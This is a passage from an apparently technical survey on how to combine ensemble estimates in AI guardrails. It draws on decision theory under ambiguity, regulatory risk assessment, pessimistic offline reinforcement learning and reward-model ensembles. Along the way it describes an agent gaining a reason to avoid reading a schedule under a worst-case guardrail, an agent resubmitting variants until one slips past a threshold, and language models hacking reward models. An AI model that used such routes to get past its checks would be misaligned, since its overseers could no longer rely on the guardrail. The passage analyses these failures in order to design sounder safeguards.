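The two-action test takes the set of priors as given, but the choice of which priors to include needs a justification. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives a set from a person's choices, but it doesn't establish which priors the person should have included. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, makes the related complaint that such theorems redescribe behaviour without explaining it. Nehring proposes that the set should contain the priors that are reasonable given the evidence, and that the decision maker should look for a choice that is robust across them.

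An ensemble's members are easy to list, but it is hard to justify treating them as the set of reasonable priors, because they depend on the random seeds and the training budget. A sixth network could raise the maximum harm estimate for the folder from 0.40 to 0.90. The plausible set is less vulnerable to this objection because its membership depends on posterior weights, though somebody still has to choose the cut-off.

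Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, raise a different objection, that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, including aversion to information. In the urn example, a maxmin decision maker initially prefers a bet on red or yellow to a bet on black or yellow. Suppose somebody then sees the drawn ball and announces that it is not yellow. Updating each prior separately puts the probability of black between 1/3 and 1, and of red between 0 and 2/3. Black now has the better worst case, so the decision maker wants to switch bets. Anyone who expects to switch would rather not hear the announcement, because the worst-case winnings are $6.67 without it and $3.33 with it.

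The same thing can happen to a guardrail. Suppose an agent must restart one of two servers tonight, and a restart causes harm if the billing program is running on that server. Two ensemble members both assign a probability of 1/3 to the program running on server 1. Member 1 assigns the remaining 2/3 to it running on server 2, and member 2 assigns the remaining 2/3 to it not running. The agent can read a schedule that shows whether the program will run, but not where.

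| | Harm from restarting server 1 | Harm from restarting server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading: member 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Before reading: member 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Before reading: maximum** | **0.33** | **0.67** |
| The program will run: member 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The program will run: member 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **The program will run: maximum** | **1** | **0.67** |

The maximum is lower for server 1 before the agent reads the schedule and lower for server 2 afterwards. If the agent doesn't read the schedule, the highest estimate of harm for the night is 0.33. If it reads the schedule and follows the maximum, that figure is 0.67, because member 1 is sure that the program will run and expects it on server 2 two times in three. An agent that plans with this guardrail in mind therefore has a reason not to read the schedule. With equal starting weights and Bayesian updating, the mean gives it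 no such reason. The mean is equal for the two servers both before and after the agent reads the schedule, and reading it does not raise the mean estimate of harm for the night.

In a published reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts that plans can reverse but does not accept that this is irrational. A theory of ambiguity can fully have only two of three properties: freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that the decision maker will still want to carry out later. Theorists differ on which property to give up, and each solution has an equivalent for the servers.

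A designer can remove the reversal by adding every combination of the members' beliefs to the set of theories, as with the rectangular sets described earlier. One combination joins member 1's certainty that the program will run with member 2's certainty that, if it runs, it will run on server 1. The maximum for server 1 is then 1 from the start, so the guardrail chooses server 2 both times, but only because of a theory that neither member holds.

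The guardrail could let its original plan affect later updates by discarding priors that would overturn that plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that this distorts beliefs and makes later choices depend on sunk costs. Siniscalchi thinks such dependence is the purpose of the approach, but shares some of their misgivings because the same information could leave different amounts of ambiguity depending on which other options had been available.

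In the approach Siniscalchi prefers, the decision maker expects the reversal. They predict what they will later choose and pick the best plan they will actually follow. On this view, refusing information reflects a trade-off between the value of the information and the value of commitment. Someone who could commit to a plan would never lose by learning more, because the plan could ignore what they learned.

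A designer can build that commitment into the guardrail's code by having it approve a whole plan, including the response to each possible reading of the schedule. But the guardrail would then have to allow the restart of server 1 even when its maximum harm estimate for that action is 1, and few designers would be comfortable with that.

Siniscalchi also argues that if people reflect on their preferences and keep them, the critics' distaste is not a reason for them to change. This is a good defence of people's preferences but a weak defence of guardrails, which have no preferences to respect. Another reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, points out that many of the criticisms do not apply to several newer models. However, a smoother rule does not by itself prevent reversals. With weights updated by Bayes' rule, the exponential average at b = 0.1 also reverses its ranking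 in the server example, favouring server 1 before the agent reads the schedule (0.33 against 0.60) and server 2 afterwards (0.64 against 0.86).

### Caution in the estimate or in the threshold

A designer who wants to err towards safety can raise the harm estimate, as taking the maximum does, or lower the threshold. American regulators debated much the same choice for cancer risks in the 1980s.

Nichols and Zeckhauser describe how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated those risks. Its staff usually gave decision makers only a "plausible upper bound", built from a series of cautious assumptions. They might assume that factories ran at full capacity, that somebody spent a lifetime at the most polluted spot, and that people were as vulnerable as the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal. Each assumption is defensible alone, but together they compound. If a risk is the product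 of five independent factors, doubling the expected value of each gives 32 times the expected risk. For one dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two values for each of three factors, and their estimates differed 35,000-fold.

Worst-case estimates exaggerate some risks more than others, which can change their order. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator may restrict the wrong one. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that using the most sensitive species exaggerates risk more as laboratories test more species, just as an ensemble's maximum rises with its size. If a person can review only 20 of an agent's proposed actions a day, ranking the actions by exaggerated estimates could use up those reviews on the safer ones.

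Their remedy is to use the expected value of the risk and put caution into the decision. They compare this to choosing between two reading programmes. If we care more about progress by poor students, we should give that progress more weight, not overstate how well a programme works for them. For a guardrail, this means using the mean and setting C from the costs.

Finkel's *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, adapted from a 1989 journal paper, defends a degree of deliberate caution. High estimates are often less extreme than they look, because many uncertain risks have a long upper tail. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20% of the homes exceeded that level. Analysts also leave things out, such as the chemicals people inhale from hot shower water. Even a "best estimate" contains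 a value judgment, because someone has to decide how to weigh overestimates against underestimates.

Finkel calculated in a National Academies appendix, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, that if the standard error of an estimate is a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times. If the standard error is a factor of 25, the mean almost equals the 95th percentile. Multiplying several 95th percentiles together might then overstate the expected risk very little, or even understate it.

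This argument is strong against using the median or the most likely value, but much weaker against Nichols and Zeckhauser, because they recommend the mean, which already takes the long tail into account. Analysts' habit of leaving out certain hazards is a better reason to raise an estimate, but correcting that known bias makes the estimate more accurate rather than more cautious.

Finkel argues for going above the mean because underestimating a harm can be worse than overestimating it. A traveller who might face a 20-minute queue at the airport leaves early, because missing the plane is worse than waiting. But the traveller doesn't need to exaggerate the queue to make that choice. Suppose the chance of a long queue is 10%, a missed flight costs $300 and the extra wait costs $5. Leaving early then costs at most $5 and saves $30 on average. The reply in the same volume, *Making Full Use of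 Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, adds that the traveller would rather know the possible delays and their probabilities than receive a single number. It also warns that if decision makers see only one cautious number, whoever chooses the assumptions behind it decides the policy.

Finkel also wants analysts to report the whole range of uncertainty, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A guardrail still has to produce a verdict, but it can also record every member's estimate so that a designer can change the level of caution later without retraining.

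On balance, caution about severe losses belongs in the threshold. The best reason to put some in the estimate is distrust of the weights, because a designer who uses the mean will treat a split ensemble and a unanimous one with the same average alike at any threshold. Either way, the designer should count the caution only once. If the members' training doubles their estimates, the maximum is twice the mean, and the designer halves C, the guardrail is eight times as strict as is justified.

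### A worst case over posteriors in SAGE

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, describes a recent guardrail proposal that builds in caution in several places. The system chooses among five responses to a request: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal with safer suggestions, internal review, and a pre-authorised incident process. It assigns each response a catastrophic loss between 0 and 1 in each of five possible situations, which range from a benign request to imminent severe harm. It then calculates each response's expected loss under a set of posteriors over the situations, rather than a single posterior, and uses the highest value. A response is admissible only if this value is no higher than a fixed ceiling, which serves as C.

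By default, the set contains every mixture of the estimated posterior, with weight 1 − ε, and any other distribution, with weight ε. The worst of these puts the whole weight of ε on the most harmful situation, which gives a short formula:

robust risk = (1 − ε) × average loss + ε × highest possible loss

If a response would cause a loss of either 0 or 1, and the mean harm estimate is m, the worst-case expected loss over posteriors is (1 − ε)m + ε. With ε = 0.05, action A from the earlier test gets 0.145 and action B gets 0.096, so B is still safer. In this simple case, comparing the worst-case loss with a threshold C gives the same verdicts as comparing m with a lower threshold, (C − ε)/(1 − ε), which is about 0.053 for C = 0.10. Using the worst case changes the ranking only if the highest possible losses differ or if ε varies from case to case. Once ε exceeds C, it also blocks every action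 that could conceivably cause a loss of 1, however reassuring the evidence. With C = 0.0001, it can therefore allow such actions only when there is almost no doubt about the posterior.

As an alternative, Eslamimehr gives the set of all distributions within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimated posterior. The worst case over this set resembles the exponential average, except that the designer fixes the size of the set and a search finds the value that corresponds to b. Eslamimehr prefers the simpler formula because an auditor can check it directly.

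SAGE weighs the drawbacks of refusing harmless requests, invading privacy, using reviewers' time and causing delay only when it chooses among admissible responses. A larger benefit raises a cost-based threshold but not SAGE's ceiling. If no response is admissible, SAGE picks the one with the lowest robust risk. When uncertainty is high or the two safest responses are nearly tied, it sends the case to internal review, or refuses if nobody has authorised a review.

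SAGE also takes the highest score from several detectors for each type of risk, so its caution could compound in the way that Nichols and Zeckhauser describe. Eslamimehr's experiment doesn't settle whether it does, because sending 84 prompts to each of ten commercial models and scoring their answers tests the models, not the worst-case rule.

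## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Another reason to put caution into the estimate is that an agent searching for the most promising action tends to find one whose estimate is too favourable, even if every estimate is right on average. Researchers have studied this problem closely in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has only recorded experience and cannot test its guesses before it has to act.

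Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe two difficulties with this setting. Whoever produced the records usually behaved differently from how the agent should, and some actions appear in the records rarely or never. The agent typically learns a value estimator, a model that predicts the total future reward from taking an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that overrates an action soon tries it and corrects the estimate, but an offline agent cannot try the action, so the error stays.

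### How selection finds the errors

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, each worth $50, and its estimates of their value are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $20. The highest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so if the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it will expect about $81 on average but get $50. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

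The errors accumulate in longer tasks because most value estimators learn partly from their own estimates of what happens next. If each of ten steps adds another $31 of inflation, the estimate for the first step is about $310 too high. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) trace this accumulation in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and point out that offline training provides no new experience to correct the errors.

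An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated harm makes the opposite error and tends to underestimate its risk. If ten actions each have a 0.05 chance of causing harm and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest estimate is on average 0.019, less than half the true risk. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that minimising a noisy estimate of cost, a numerical measure of harm, selects underestimates even if the noise averages zero.

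A guardrail doesn't choose actions, but it has this problem too if the agent can keep proposing variants until one passes. Suppose every variant has a true harm probability of 0.08, the threshold is C = 0.05, and one model's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02. A single variant has a 7% chance of passing. With 20 variants, the chance that at least one passes is 75%. With an ensemble of five models whose errors are independent, that chance falls to about 0.8% under the mean and to less than 1 in 30,000 under the maximum. If all five models make the same errors, the chance stays at 75% under both rules.

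### From several estimators to a cautious choice

The usual remedy is to train several value estimators on the same records, starting from different initial weights. For each action, the agent takes the lowest estimate, or the mean estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation. It then chooses the action for which this figure is highest.

Suppose three estimators value a familiar action at $48, $50 and $52, and an unfamiliar one at $20, $60 and $100. The unfamiliar action has the higher mean, $60 to $50, but the familiar one has the higher minimum, $48 to $20. The familiar action also scores higher on the mean minus one standard deviation, $48 to $27.

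With only two estimators, taking the minimum is the same as subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, because the standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues use this version, and subtract exactly one standard deviation in all their tests. They also keep the cautious choice close to the action the agent would otherwise take, because their approximation of the lower bound is accurate only near that action. For two harm estimates, the mean plus one standard deviation is likewise the maximum.

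The middle step is difficult because training on recorded actions does little to control a network's estimates for other actions. Bai and colleagues found that penalising disagreement only in the updates for recorded actions was not enough, so they add artificial training examples. Each example pairs a recorded situation with an action that the current policy would choose there, and its target is the network's own estimate minus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation. The multiple starts large, when the estimates are poor, and shrinks as training goes on. The resulting penalty is small for actions that resemble the recorded ones and large for those that don't.

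### What lower confidence bounds guarantee

Chen and colleagues use an example with two actions to show why it helps to subtract a penalty and use a lower confidence bound. One action has an average reward of 1 and the other an average of 0, both with random noise of standard deviation 1. The data contain many rewards from the better action but only one from the worse.

An agent that picks the action with the higher recorded average chooses the worse one about 16% of the time, because the worse action's single recorded payment is above 1 that often by luck. More records of the better action don't help. With two actions and 95% confidence, the penalty that Chen and colleagues use is 3.19 divided by the square root of the number of records. With 1,000 records, the better action's estimate drops by only 0.10, while the worse action's estimate, based on one record, drops by 3.19. With the penalty,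 the agent chooses wrongly only if the single payment exceeds about 4.09, which happens roughly once in 45,000 times.

The general proof is short. Suppose the estimate e for every action is within its penalty b of the true value v. Write e\*, b\* and v\* for the best action, and e, b and v for the action with the highest lower bound. Then:

v ≥ e − b ≥ e\* − b\* ≥ v\* − 2b\*

The chosen action is therefore worse than the best one by at most 2b\*, twice the penalty on the best action, however little the agent knows about the other actions. If the agent used the plain estimates, the limit would be b\* + b, where b, the penalty on the chosen action, could be huge.

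For harm, the equivalent rule adds the penalty to the estimate and picks the action with the lowest total. If the records contain plenty of experience with one safe way of doing a job, the agent will choose something almost as safe. This guarantee is of little use if the records cover only dangerous ways. It also requires penalties at least as large as the errors in the estimates, and outside simplified settings the standard deviation of a neural ensemble is not guaranteed to be that large.

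Similar guarantees exist for tasks with many steps, but they can require far more data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simple pessimistic method for tasks of H steps. The number of records it needs to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the sixth power of H, whereas the theoretical minimum grows with the fourth. For a 20-step task, the simple method may need up to 400 times the minimum. A refined version closes this gap when the required accuracy is high. Chen and colleagues present another method that comes close to the minimum at every level of accuracy, though for a slightly different kind of task. It bases the penalty on how much the recorded outcomes varied, rather than on the widest possible range.

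### Pessimism is not the only optimal rule

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* that fixed data alone are not enough reason to prefer pessimism. They compared three rules for choosing one action from fixed records: subtract a penalty from the estimate (pessimistic), use the plain estimate (neutral), or add a bonus (optimistic). They measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is, on average, than the best one. With suitable penalties and bonuses, all three rules are nearly minimax-optimal, meaning their worst-case regret is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible.

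The two-action example in the table shows why. Its records contain 1,000 payments from a common action and one from a rare action, and the penalty or bonus is the same as above.

| True average payments | Regret, pessimistic | Regret, neutral | Regret, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common action 1, rare action 0 | 0.00002 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Common action 0.5, rare action 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0001 |

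Pessimism is almost perfect in the top row and almost always wrong in the bottom row. The agent can't determine from the records which row it is in, because that depends on an action with a single record. The worst-case regret of any rule is therefore limited by the action with the fewest records.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. For any rule, there is a problem on which some other minimax-optimal rule has far lower regret, and the ratio of their regrets has no upper limit as the data grow.

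They do find two arguments for pessimism, however. Pessimism works well if the records cover at least one good action thoroughly, whereas optimism needs them to cover all the actions that are worse than some good one, which is a much stricter requirement when there are many actions. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have plentiful records, the pessimistic rule has a better regret bound than the optimistic one in at least 99.6% of cases. In simulations that measured actual regret, pessimism and optimism were each best half the time with only two actions, but pessimism was the best of the three rules on a growing share of problems as the number of actions increased.

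The other argument depends on how we measure success. If we compare regret with the difficulty of predicting the best action's value from the records, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal and the other two can be arbitrarily worse. This favours pessimism when an agent learns from competent people, because their records contain a lot of information about good actions.

Regret is an incomplete measure for a guardrail in an important way, because it treats a missed gain of $5,000 and a loss of $5,000 as equally bad and doesn't distinguish reversible losses from irreversible ones. A designer who thinks irreversible harm is worse has a reason for caution that these theorems neither support nor refute.

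### Where the penalty enters training

An agent can be pessimistic at every training update or only at the end, when it compares actions. In the simulations by Ghasemipour and colleagues described earlier, a penalty that all ensemble members shared during training sometimes turned into a bonus. A small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the penalty for an action's own uncertainty is 0.02 and the penalty at the next step is 0.10. A network's predictions are linked, so raising one can lower another, and the next step's penalty might reach the current estimate with a weight of −0.9. With shared targets, the total penalty is then 0.02 − 0.9 × 0.10 = −0.07, which is a bonus. If each member learns from its own predictions instead, the negative weight applies to that member's error before the standard deviation is computed. With independent errors, the standard deviation is √(0.02² + 0.09²),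 about 0.09, and subtracting it always lowers the estimate.

The difference was large in tests on D4RL, a standard collection of offline learning tasks. In six of them, a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze after learning from recordings of other journeys. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared their independent ensembles with two shared versions, one using the minimum and the other the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Both shared versions failed completely, with either 4 or 64 members. The independent ensembles averaged about 74 with 4 members and 84 with 64, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The previous best method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids estimating actions missing from the data, averaged 63.

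With 4 members, the shared minimum matched the independent ensemble on simpler walking and running tasks. With 64 members, its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets, while the independent ensemble's did not change. The shared version that subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation did worse than a single network. The code for the three versions differs by only two lines.

The independent ensembles were far more pessimistic than they appear from their formula. In the maze tasks, Ghasemipour and colleagues subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the mean. With 4 members, the lowest estimate can't be more than √3, or 1.73, standard deviations below the mean, so subtracting four gives a figure below every member's estimate unless they all agree. This is much more cautious than taking the minimum, so the independent ensembles may owe some of their success to the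 extreme penalty as well as to independence. On datasets that contained little except expert behaviour, they found that even this was not always enough. The members had no examples of bad actions to learn from, so the researchers had to lower the estimates for the policy's actions directly.

Training 64 independent networks was also slow, at about a ninth of the speed of training one. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights take less compute, but they were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings. A guardrail built by adding several small outputs to one large model may have the same problem.

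### Ensembles of cost estimators

Safe reinforcement learning is the closest match to a guardrail, because the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Wu and colleagues point out that errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates. An agent can still choose well if all its reward estimates are too high, as long as their order is right, but a cost estimate has to be on the correct side of the limit.

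Wu and colleagues train several cost estimators and use their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. An ordinary method without this correction severely underestimated costs and often exceeded the cost limit. When they varied the multiple in simulated robot tasks, setting it to zero, which leaves the plain mean, led to significantly more violations, and on two tasks the agent never learned to stay within the limit. Larger multiples generally reduced costs, but the largest also reduced reward. Because only the multiple changed, this is good evidence that raising the cost estimate can prevent violations.

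The exception was a task where costs were rare. Early in training, the raised estimate was still not above the true cost, which Wu and colleagues explain by saying that rare costs are harder to learn. A guardrail against rare harms has the same difficulty. If no member of the ensemble has seen enough examples of the harm, their estimates can all be low and close together, so adding the standard deviation barely raises the combined estimate.

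They also tested the full method on an advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. It had to maximise their payments while meeting each advertiser's target for return on investment, and it could update its policy only once a week. These are the results for the last two of the four weeks, with payments in the platform's normalised units. CUP was the strongest of the four rival methods in both weeks. WCSAC, another rival, is cautious in a different way, using expected shortfall in place of the expected cost.

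| Method | Payments, week 3 | Violation rate, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Violation rate, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 208.65 | 18.15% | 226.37 | 17.26% |
| CUP | 59.47 | 20.88% | 95.80 | 19.50% |
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.57% | 25.61 | 22.70% |

The method earned more and violated fewer targets, so caution did not have to reduce reward here. But the methods differ in many ways besides the cost estimate, and a violation rate of 17% would be unacceptable for most harms that guardrails are meant to prevent. The agent also received new data every week. In the robot tasks, fresh data near the cost limit gradually reduced the ensemble's disagreement, which let the agent become less cautious without breaking the limit. A fully offline agent can't reduce disagreement this way, and Wu and colleagues leave that case to future work.

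Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) present a fully offline method in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. It combines a pessimistic cost estimate with a policy that stays close to the recorded behaviour. They report that it consistently meets cost limits and earns more reward than earlier methods on a standard set of robot tasks. This result does not isolate the effect of the pessimistic estimate, because staying close to safe recorded behaviour would reduce costs even with a neutral one.

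They also prove an upper limit on how much the expected total cost can rise as the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour, but the limit is very loose for long tasks. Suppose each step can cost at most 1 and the discount factor, which shrinks the weight of each later step, is 0.99. Even if the policy differs from the recorded behaviour by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.0001, the formula allows the total cost to rise by 141, which is more than the highest possible total of 100.

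### Tuning the pessimism to the data

A fixed penalty can be too strong for one dataset and too weak for another. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adjusts the penalty to each situation the agent encounters. It divides the disagreement among an ensemble of value estimators by a high quantile of the ensemble's prediction errors on records held back from training. The higher this ratio, the more the method lowers the value estimate. Dividing by the errors deals with the problem of scale that arose with the exponential average.

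On nine D4RL walking and running tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2, and IQL, the method it builds on, averaged 81.6. UNIQ scored higher than IQL on all nine, most clearly where the records mixed many kinds of behaviour. EDAC, the large diversified ensemble of An and colleagues, averaged 92.9 with a fixed penalty for each task, but its estimated memory use was roughly ten times as high as UNIQ's.

Upadhyay also concludes that no single penalty works everywhere. In a test on four tasks, a multiple of 1 scored 77.4 on one task but only 13.7 on another. A multiple of 0 did better on both, scoring 82.5 and 58.1, and its average across the four tasks was 57.7, close to the full method's 59.4. These results are better evidence against a large extra penalty than for an adaptive one. They also come from a single training run, and the full method scored 59.3 on the second task in this test but 101.6 in the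 main comparison, so small differences mean little. Rescaling the disagreement seemed to matter, since the score on the second task fell to 16.1 without it.

### Averaging over possible worlds instead

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty. Its method, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of how the world responds to actions and treats them as an approximate posterior. It trains an agent to get the highest average reward across the models, which applies the mean rule to a whole course of action. The agent also remembers what has happened so far and can change its behaviour as it finds out which models are wrong.

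They illustrate the advantage with a two-armed slot machine. The records cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never tries the unknown arm, while the averaging agent tries it briefly and keeps whichever arm is better. Suppose the agent has 100 pulls, the unknown arm pays out either 10% or 90% of the time, and ten tries are enough to tell which. The averaging agent can then expect 46 payouts if the unknown arm is bad and 90 if it is good, while the pessimistic agent can expect 50 either way.

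This argument depends on being able to afford the tries, so it applies only to harms that are small or that people can undo.

NEUBAY beat the best previous results on 7 of 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, it averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method. On the mazes, it averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best other method that learned a model of the world. It tended to do well when the data came from poor or varied behaviour. When the data came from fairly good but narrow behaviour, it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. This fits the theory of Xiao and colleagues, in which pessimism does best when the data cover good actions well.

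Ni and colleagues also added a penalty for disagreement to their own method, leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows the average scores, with the penalty expressed relative to the average disagreement in each dataset.

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
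| D4RL robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| D4RL mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties generally reduced average performance, but the effect varied widely. On one dataset of a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to pessimism, because Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty. They did so by testing agents in the real task, as most researchers in this field do, but somebody with only a fixed dataset couldn't.

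The average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks also fell with fewer models, from 80.1 with 100 to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5. We therefore shouldn't expect a guardrail that averages five estimates to match results from an average over 100.

NEUBAY still uses disagreement between its models. It trains the agent on sequences of events that the models predict, and cuts a sequence short when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. It doesn't lower the predicted reward or treat an unfamiliar action as bad. A guardrail could do the equivalent by using the mean as its harm estimate and sending an action to a person when the ensemble's members disagree more than they did on any action in their training data.

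## Worst-case and mean scoring in reward model ensembles

Reward models allow a more direct comparison than robot tasks. Researchers can keep an ensemble fixed, change only the aggregation rule, and let a language model search hard for answers that the ensemble overrates. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, learn from comparisons in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard approach assumes that these choices depend only on the difference between the scores:

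P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of 1 point means people should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%.

Reward hacking happens when a language model produces answers that score high without being good. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to an arithmetic problem near the top of 1,000 answers. It ranked a short, correct solution to another problem 976th. Searching for the highest score tends to find such errors, for the same reason that an offline agent tends to pick overrated actions.

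The comparison with harm estimates is limited because reward models don't share a scale. A member's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding 10 points to all of them changes none of its predictions, but it can change the lowest score in the ensemble. Suppose one member scores two answers 2 and 1.5, and another scores them 1 and 4. The minimum favours the second answer, 1.5 to 1. If the other member's scores were 11 and 14, the minimum would favour the first answer, 2 to 1.5, while the mean would favour the second either way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by training each member to keep the sum of its scores for each pair of answers close to zero. Harm estimates don't have this problem because probabilities already share a scale.

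A reward model also doesn't block answers, and the language model always gives one. A rule that lowers every score by 1 point therefore has no effect, whereas a rule that raises every harm estimate by 0.10 could stop an agent from acting at all. Experiments with reward models thus test how well each rule ranks answers, but not how many harmless actions it would block.

### The case for pessimism

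To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know how good the answers really are. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained five much smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters, on the same labels, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often.

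They compared the mean with two pessimistic rules, the lowest score and the variance penalty, under two kinds of search. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest combined score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

With n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the gold score of the chosen answers over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean achieved large gains too, so these figures don't measure the advantage of pessimism, which appeared only with noisy labels. With those labels, the gold score eventually started to fall as n grew under the mean, but not under the two pessimistic rules.

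Reinforcement learning was a harder test. When nothing else restrained the language model, the pessimistic rules gave the best final results but only reduced reward hacking. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, with a weight of 0.01, stopped the hacking under either pessimistic rule with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the answers significantly worse. With noisy labels, the mean did best with a weight of 0.1, ten times what the pessimistic rules needed.

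Coste and colleagues also measured how much the members disagreed during this training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times under the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the language model was exploiting answers that only some members overrated, which is the problem pessimism should solve.

However, the noise in this experiment was unusually favourable to pessimistic scoring. Randomly reversed labels don't consistently favour any kind of answer, so each ensemble member fits them differently and the errors show up as disagreement. Human annotators can make the same mistake repeatedly, such as preferring longer answers, and every member can then learn it.

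### Human labels and more varied members

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for two of their three tasks: summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They also varied the ensemble members more, pretraining five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuning each one five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size, which they grouped into ensembles of five that differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed.

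Reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than those that shared one, especially about answers that one of them had selected. When one of the largest reward models picked the better of two summaries, it scored its choice 0.15 points higher on average than reward models from other pretraining runs did. When it picked the best of 64, the gap was 0.53 points. Reward models that shared its pretraining overrated its choices, scoring the best of 64 only 0.25 points lower than it did.

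The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the ensemble's choice to an ordinary answer from the same language model. The ensembles chose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers, and their members had different pretraining seeds except where noted.

| Rule | Summaries, smallest reward models | Summaries, largest | Assistant, smallest | Assistant, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
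| Mean, fine-tuning seeds only | 70.0% | 87.3% | 74.1% | 80.5% |
| Mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 75.2% | 81.6% |
| Median | 71.5% | 88.9% | 74.9% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 73.1% | 89.5% | 74.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 72.7% | 88.3% | 74.1% | 79.2% |

The mean did best in three of the four columns, and the pessimistic rules were slightly ahead only for summaries with the smallest reward models. This doesn't contradict Coste and colleagues' results, because choosing from 64 answers is a much weaker search than choosing from 12,500. A standard measure of distance from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers, and it is about 3.2 for 64 answers and about 8.4 for 12,500.

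Reinforcement learning optimized the reward more strongly, and here the diversity of the ensemble members mattered a lot. The next table gives the larger reward model's scores for assistant answers under the weakest penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues tried for that size. The penalty discourages moving away from the original model.

| Members | Rule | Smallest reward models | Largest reward models |
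|---|---|---|---|
| One | none | −0.35 | 2.25 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | Mean | 0.04 | 2.56 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.24 | 2.48 |
| Five pretraining seeds | Mean | 1.22 | 2.65 |
| Five pretraining seeds | Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.64 | 2.69 |

With the smallest reward models, switching from fine-tuning to pretraining seeds raised the mean's result by 1.18 points, about twice the largest difference between the rules. Penalising disagreement helped the less diverse ensemble and hurt the more diverse one. This pattern reversed with the largest reward models, though the differences were small. The same happened with summaries, so these results don't consistently favour either rule. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that the mean is not the one correct rule, because different rules are vulnerable to different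 combinations of errors.

### Hacks that every member rewarded

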